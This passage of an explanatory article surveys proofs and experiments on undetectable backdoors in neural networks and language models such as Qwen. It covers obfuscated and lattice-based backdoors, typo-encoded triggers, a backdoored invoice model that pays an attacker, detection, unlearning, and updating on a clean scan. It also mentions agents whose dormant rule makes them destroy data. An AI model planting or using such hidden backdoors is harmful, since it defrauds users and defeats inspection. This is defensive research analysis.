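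1. The first is the honest model.
2. The second also contains a truly random string and a hidden behaviour that switches on if the input includes the string's seed. No such seed exists, so the behaviour never switches on and the program always acts like the honest model. After obfuscation, nobody can tell the two apart.
3. The third has a string that the attacker made from a secret seed. The attacker can now switch on the hidden behaviour. But nobody can distinguish this string from a random one, so the third program looks like the second.

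The backdoored model therefore looks like the honest one, even to someone who has all the weights. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that nobody can reproduce the attack by studying examples of it. The obfuscation also hides this check.

Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation but thought its guarantees were too weak for this purpose. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem by requiring honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too, since obfuscation would be suspicious if only the attacker used it. They argue that companies have reasons to obfuscate anyway, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for real neural networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the obfuscated circuits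 make even the honest models in this theorem contrived.

### The version for language models

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a backdoor in a language model can be white-box undetectable. The released model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a secret code in the prompt switches from the first to the second. Once this model is obfuscated, no efficient test can distinguish it from an honestly obfuscated one, even with full access to the model.

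An attacker can change the last digits of numbers in a loan application, but a prompt consists of words. The theorem therefore also assumes that the attacker can hide a code in ordinary text. The paper's example is typos, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. In the invoice example, the fraud would then depend on which words in the invoice were misspelled instead of on the name "Halden Freight".

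A code of 128 random bits would need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled. Somebody would surely notice, so a real attacker would need a subtler method. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that running each prompt through a spelling corrector first would disable this version. They leave open whether a language model's backdoor can also be non-replicable, partly because text has no obvious equivalent of a number's last digits to hold a signature.

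According to *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, can contain planted backdoors that no efficient method based on the model's internal activity can detect.

### Hidden even from unlimited computing power

An inspector with unlimited time could defeat all the backdoors above, for example by trying every possible key. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one that would remain almost undetectable even then. Their theorem covers networks with many layers, but only under three conditions:

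- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses $n$ input values into a smaller number, $m$.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer chooses a secret key, a list of $n$ numbers that are each 1 or −1, and then draws a first layer that almost cancels it. Adding the key to any input changes every value in the input but hardly changes the output.

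Honest networks of this type almost certainly have such keys too, but the honest trainer doesn't know one, and finding a key from the finished matrix is as hard as solving lattice problems. An inspector with unlimited computing power could establish that a key exists, but this would do little to distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one.

The inspector's advantage is not quite zero, because matrices with more keys than average are slightly more likely to come from a malicious trainer. The best possible advantage is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses 10,000 values into 100, this is

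$\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$

With a false-positive rate of 5%, a clean result would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 1 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.9. This is weak evidence, but stronger than a test with a negligible advantage could provide. Even an efficient test can achieve roughly this advantage, so this backdoor is less well hidden from ordinary inspectors than the random-features backdoor. An auditor with hundreds of separately trained models from the same company could combine the evidence from them, but most users have only one model.

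The backdoor is also less useful to a fraudster because it keeps the output nearly the same when the input changes, so it couldn't turn a rejected loan into an approved one. It could make a system treat two different inputs as the same. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the network's internal representation of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another boot. Nobody without the key can efficiently produce pairs that are anywhere near as close. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use the same key to prove who trained a model.

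### Networks that have been through ordinary training

The white-box proofs for random features and compressed inputs work because the honest first-layer weights come from a known distribution, so an attacker can aim for backdoored weights whose distribution provably resembles it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that no formula describes what weights should look like after ordinary training. Its method hides a sparse pattern in image classifiers that are already trained. Bogdanov and colleagues say the paper proves undetectability against efficient inspectors and includes extensive experiments, though under different assumptions from theirs.

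*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the idea to modern image classifiers. It gives a proof for an idealised setting, and in experiments, defences that examine the weights didn't work against the backdoor. But it doesn't prove full white-box undetectability for real networks. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights. The experiments are much weaker evidence than a proof, because someone could still invent a better defence.

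The lack of such a description also hampers inspectors, who will struggle to identify suspicious weights if they don't know what weights without a backdoor look like.

### Limits on detectors in general

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no single detector can work against every attacker, except when the data can take only very few different values. The proof is statistical and applies to detectors that assume nothing about the attacker. A working detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack, even if its designers never state one. BAIT, for example, assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed response. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations, as it has in many experiments.

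*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models backdoor defence as a game in which an attacker changes how a function behaves on one input, the trigger, and a defender tries to detect the change. Defence is possible because the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defending is easier than learning.

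If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so the same limit should apply to neural networks as a whole. A defence could still succeed for a narrower group, such as networks produced by a particular training method.

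## How far the proofs apply to released language models

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues published proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, and concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. Their proofs mostly concern models quite unlike Qwen, so they don't show that a clean scan of Qwen is meaningless just because Alibaba could have planted an undetectable backdoor. A clean scan may still be meaningless for some kinds of backdoor, but the proofs don't establish this.

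### Gaps between the theorems and Qwen

The 2022 white-box proofs apply only to "very specific" models, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out. The proofs depend on a single hidden layer of random numbers that training never adjusts. Qwen and DeepSeek models have dozens of layers, and their developers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the model's errors. Nobody has shown that a secret hidden in the starting weights would survive this training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds that an attacker with only one layer doesn't have to account for how a change in one layer affects the next.

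The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies to networks with many layers, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers. The first layer of a language model is normally a table that lists trained numbers for each token.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved what is, in theory, the closest result for language models. But it holds only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't known to do so.

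The black-box theorem covers any classifier, but only against testers who "may not look at its implementation". Anyone can download Qwen's weights and look for the mechanism that checks signatures. This advantage is still theoretical, because none of the detectors researchers have tried on Qwen or DeepSeek derivatives looks for such a mechanism.

Even a theorem that covered Qwen exactly would prove only that a backdoor could exist. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. The paper examines an attack in which a dormant rule spreads among many AI agents and a later message makes them destroy data. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole attack by 5 August 2026.

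### What a developer could still do

No theorem covers models like Qwen, but detection may still fail on them, since nobody has proved that a reliable detector for large transformers exists. The gap between the research and released language models is narrowing, as the experiments in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* include trained transformer image classifiers.

One weaker result already applies to transformer language models. Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a model's weights, and no efficient method can find an input that sets it off, even with full access to the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that this falls short of white-box undetectability, because an inspector might still recognise the added functions. But any search that has to provoke the harmful behaviour, including Microsoft's trigger scanner,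 would fail, so a clean result from such a search is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

Someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this attacker can't give a trigger the protection of a secret key. The argument treats the backdoor as a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers:

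1. The attacker labels some inputs according to the rule and trains the model on them.
2. If the training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule is too hard to learn, as with valid digital signatures, the attacker's training fails and the model never acquires the backdoor.

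Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it was a full random key.

This result is about working out a trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. A firm that had already discovered hundreds of fraudulent payments to "Halden Freight" could use them to learn what triggers the fraud, but without any suspicions it would have no examples to learn from.

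The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training. DeepSeek and Alibaba could do both with their own models. Researchers have tested detectors almost entirely on backdoors they created by training models on poisoned examples, so the published detection rates may be a poor guide to how well detectors would catch a backdoor planted by a careful developer.

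Further training by users may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can be made to persist through gradient descent, so someone who fine-tuned a model containing it could pass the backdoor on without knowing.

### Checking each input as it arrives

It may be enough for a user to notice when an input sets off a backdoor, without deciding whether the model has one. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu study this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where the defender has the model and one input, and has to flag the input if it is the trigger.

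Their general method is to train fresh models on the suspect's own answers and let them vote. Suppose that one invoice in 1,000 comes from Halden Freight. The defender trains many small models, each on the suspect's answers to 200 random invoices. The chance that a given small model sees a Halden Freight invoice is

$1-0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$

so most of them never learn the fraud. When a Halden Freight invoice arrives, the suspect gives the attacker's account number, most of the small models give the real one, and the defender stops the payment. (A program that compared the number with the firm's records would be cheaper, but many tasks have no such record.)

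The method works only if 200 examples are enough to learn the honest task. In the theorem, the number needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If the dimension is $d$ and the backdoor affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the best possible defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$. A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against because the defender can train on more examples without including one that triggers it.

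This guarantee is close to useless for large language models. If Qwen3-4B had a VC dimension of 4 billion, a rough guess based on its parameter count, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 4 billion. Real models often learn from far fewer examples than such worst-case bounds require, so the voting method might still work for invoices, but this would have to be tested.

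The theorem also assumes that the trigger is random. This might be true for an attacker who has to serve whichever client turns up, but an attacker who plans ahead can choose the trigger. For example, they could choose a supplier whose invoices have such a strange layout that the small models would misread them anyway, so a disagreement would be weak evidence of fraud. Christiano and colleagues write that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose the trigger.

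Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a much faster defence. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long path, so the defender only needs to count the questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep about once in a million times. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, flagging every input that gets that deep would cause false alarms at most 0.1% of the time. This defence examines how the model reached its answer and requires no training. Nobody has found an equally simple sign of a backdoor in a transformer.

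Researchers have had some success in practice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested methods for spotting triggered inputs in language models with planted backdoors. With a simple trigger, the paper's new method and those based on the model's internal activity all had an area under the curve above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a complex trigger that depended on context, the new method was nearly perfect, while two of the older ones were close to chance. Training a model to disguise its internal activity made the other methods worse, but the new one scored perfectly on that model. As with most detectors, the developers chose the backdoors used in the tests.

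### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes get safe answers from a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

Their simplest case is a task in which the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose that a bank's model gives each loan application a score, and that the correct score is linear. To score a suspicious application, the bank proceeds as follows:

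1. It picks two random points on a straight line with the application. It chooses them so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible applications.
2. It asks the model to score only those two points. Say that they lie 2 and 3 units from the application and score 50 and 60.
3. It extends the line back. The score rises by 10 per unit, so the application should score 30.
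4. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted scores don't matter.

The model never receives the suspicious application, so a secret signature in the application's last digits has no effect. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of details in an application, whereas training a new linear model would require more data for each added detail. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 50 details, the basic theorem requires the model's scores on most inputs to be 1,000 times as precise as the final answer.

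The paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of these results rely on an assumption about the correct answers, but they assume only that the model is accurate on most inputs. The model can contain any backdoor, so cryptography doesn't help the attacker. But nobody knows a formula of this kind for the correct response to a prompt, and there is no straight line between the texts of two invoices. The paper leaves open whether the method extends to functions that are common in real data.

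A different remedy, suggested by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, is to add random noise to each input before the model processes it. This can disrupt a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input, but the user has to know roughly how large they are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

The most relevant evidence for language models comes from an unlearning experiment in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026). The experiment covered six models, including Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

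The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other backdoors still worked. The training took only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. One text in 100, or about 205 in total, contained the trigger followed by its normal continuation. As a control, the team ran the same training without triggers, and the backdoors still worked.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. The fixed sentences still appeared almost 100% of the time on average unless the team targeted them directly. The fixed-sentence backdoors also resisted indirect removal in the other models.

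Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, in the hope that any unknown backdoors disappear too. The idea is promising, partly because the removal didn't substantially harm the models' general abilities. It also sometimes worked across stages of training. The developers of the Gaperon models had deliberately planted the language backdoors during the original training, and Bouger's team added the others later. Removing a backdoor from one stage could weaken one from the other.

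But no attacker had tried to make these backdoors hard to remove, and all the triggers were of the same type. The invoice model might also be a difficult case, because it always substitutes the same account number, which makes it more like the fixed sentences than like a change of language. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed responses, so it might complement unlearning. Somebody who used unlearning on an official Qwen release would have no direct way to tell whether it had removed anything.

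### Updating on a clean scan

A numerical example shows the effect of these uncertainties. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 1% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, that a model has a backdoor. They run a detector that catches 36 of 41 planted backdoors and raises no false alarms, as Microsoft's scanner did on its main test, and it finds nothing.

If every attacker used the kind of backdoor in that test, the scanner would miss 5 in 41. If a share $u$ of attackers uses a kind that it never catches, the chance of a miss is

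$\beta = u + (1-u)\times\dfrac{5}{41}$

With no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by $\beta$. The odds start at 1 to 99.

| Share of attackers using a kind the scanner never catches | Chance of missing a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.12% |
| Half | 56% | 0.56% |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 0.91% |
| All | 100% | 1% |

A clean scan is strong evidence against a backdoor in the situation described in the table's first row, but no evidence in the situation described in the last. The claim that a clean scan of Qwen means nothing depends on the last row applying, and the proofs don't show that someone who planted a backdoor in Qwen would be in that situation.

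None of the inputs is known for an official DeepSeek or Qwen release, and the 1% starting estimate could be far too high or far too low. Matsuoka treats a developer's nationality as no evidence of a backdoor, while someone who thinks Beijing could pressure Alibaba into planting one might start at 10%. That person's estimate would fall to 1.3% in the first row and stay at 10% in the last.

The catch rate comes from small models with one kind of backdoor. Using only the rate for the distilled DeepSeek model (4 of 6), the figure in the first row would be 0.34%. The false-alarm rate matters less, because raising it to 21%, the highest value that fits the data, would raise the first-row figure only to 0.16%.

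The most important figure is the share of attackers who use a kind of backdoor that the scanner never catches, and nobody has data on it. Such a backdoor doesn't need cryptography. An amateur could make the invoice model by fine-tuning Qwen on altered invoices, and it would probably pass Microsoft's scanner. The share could therefore be high even if no attacker has read the proofs.
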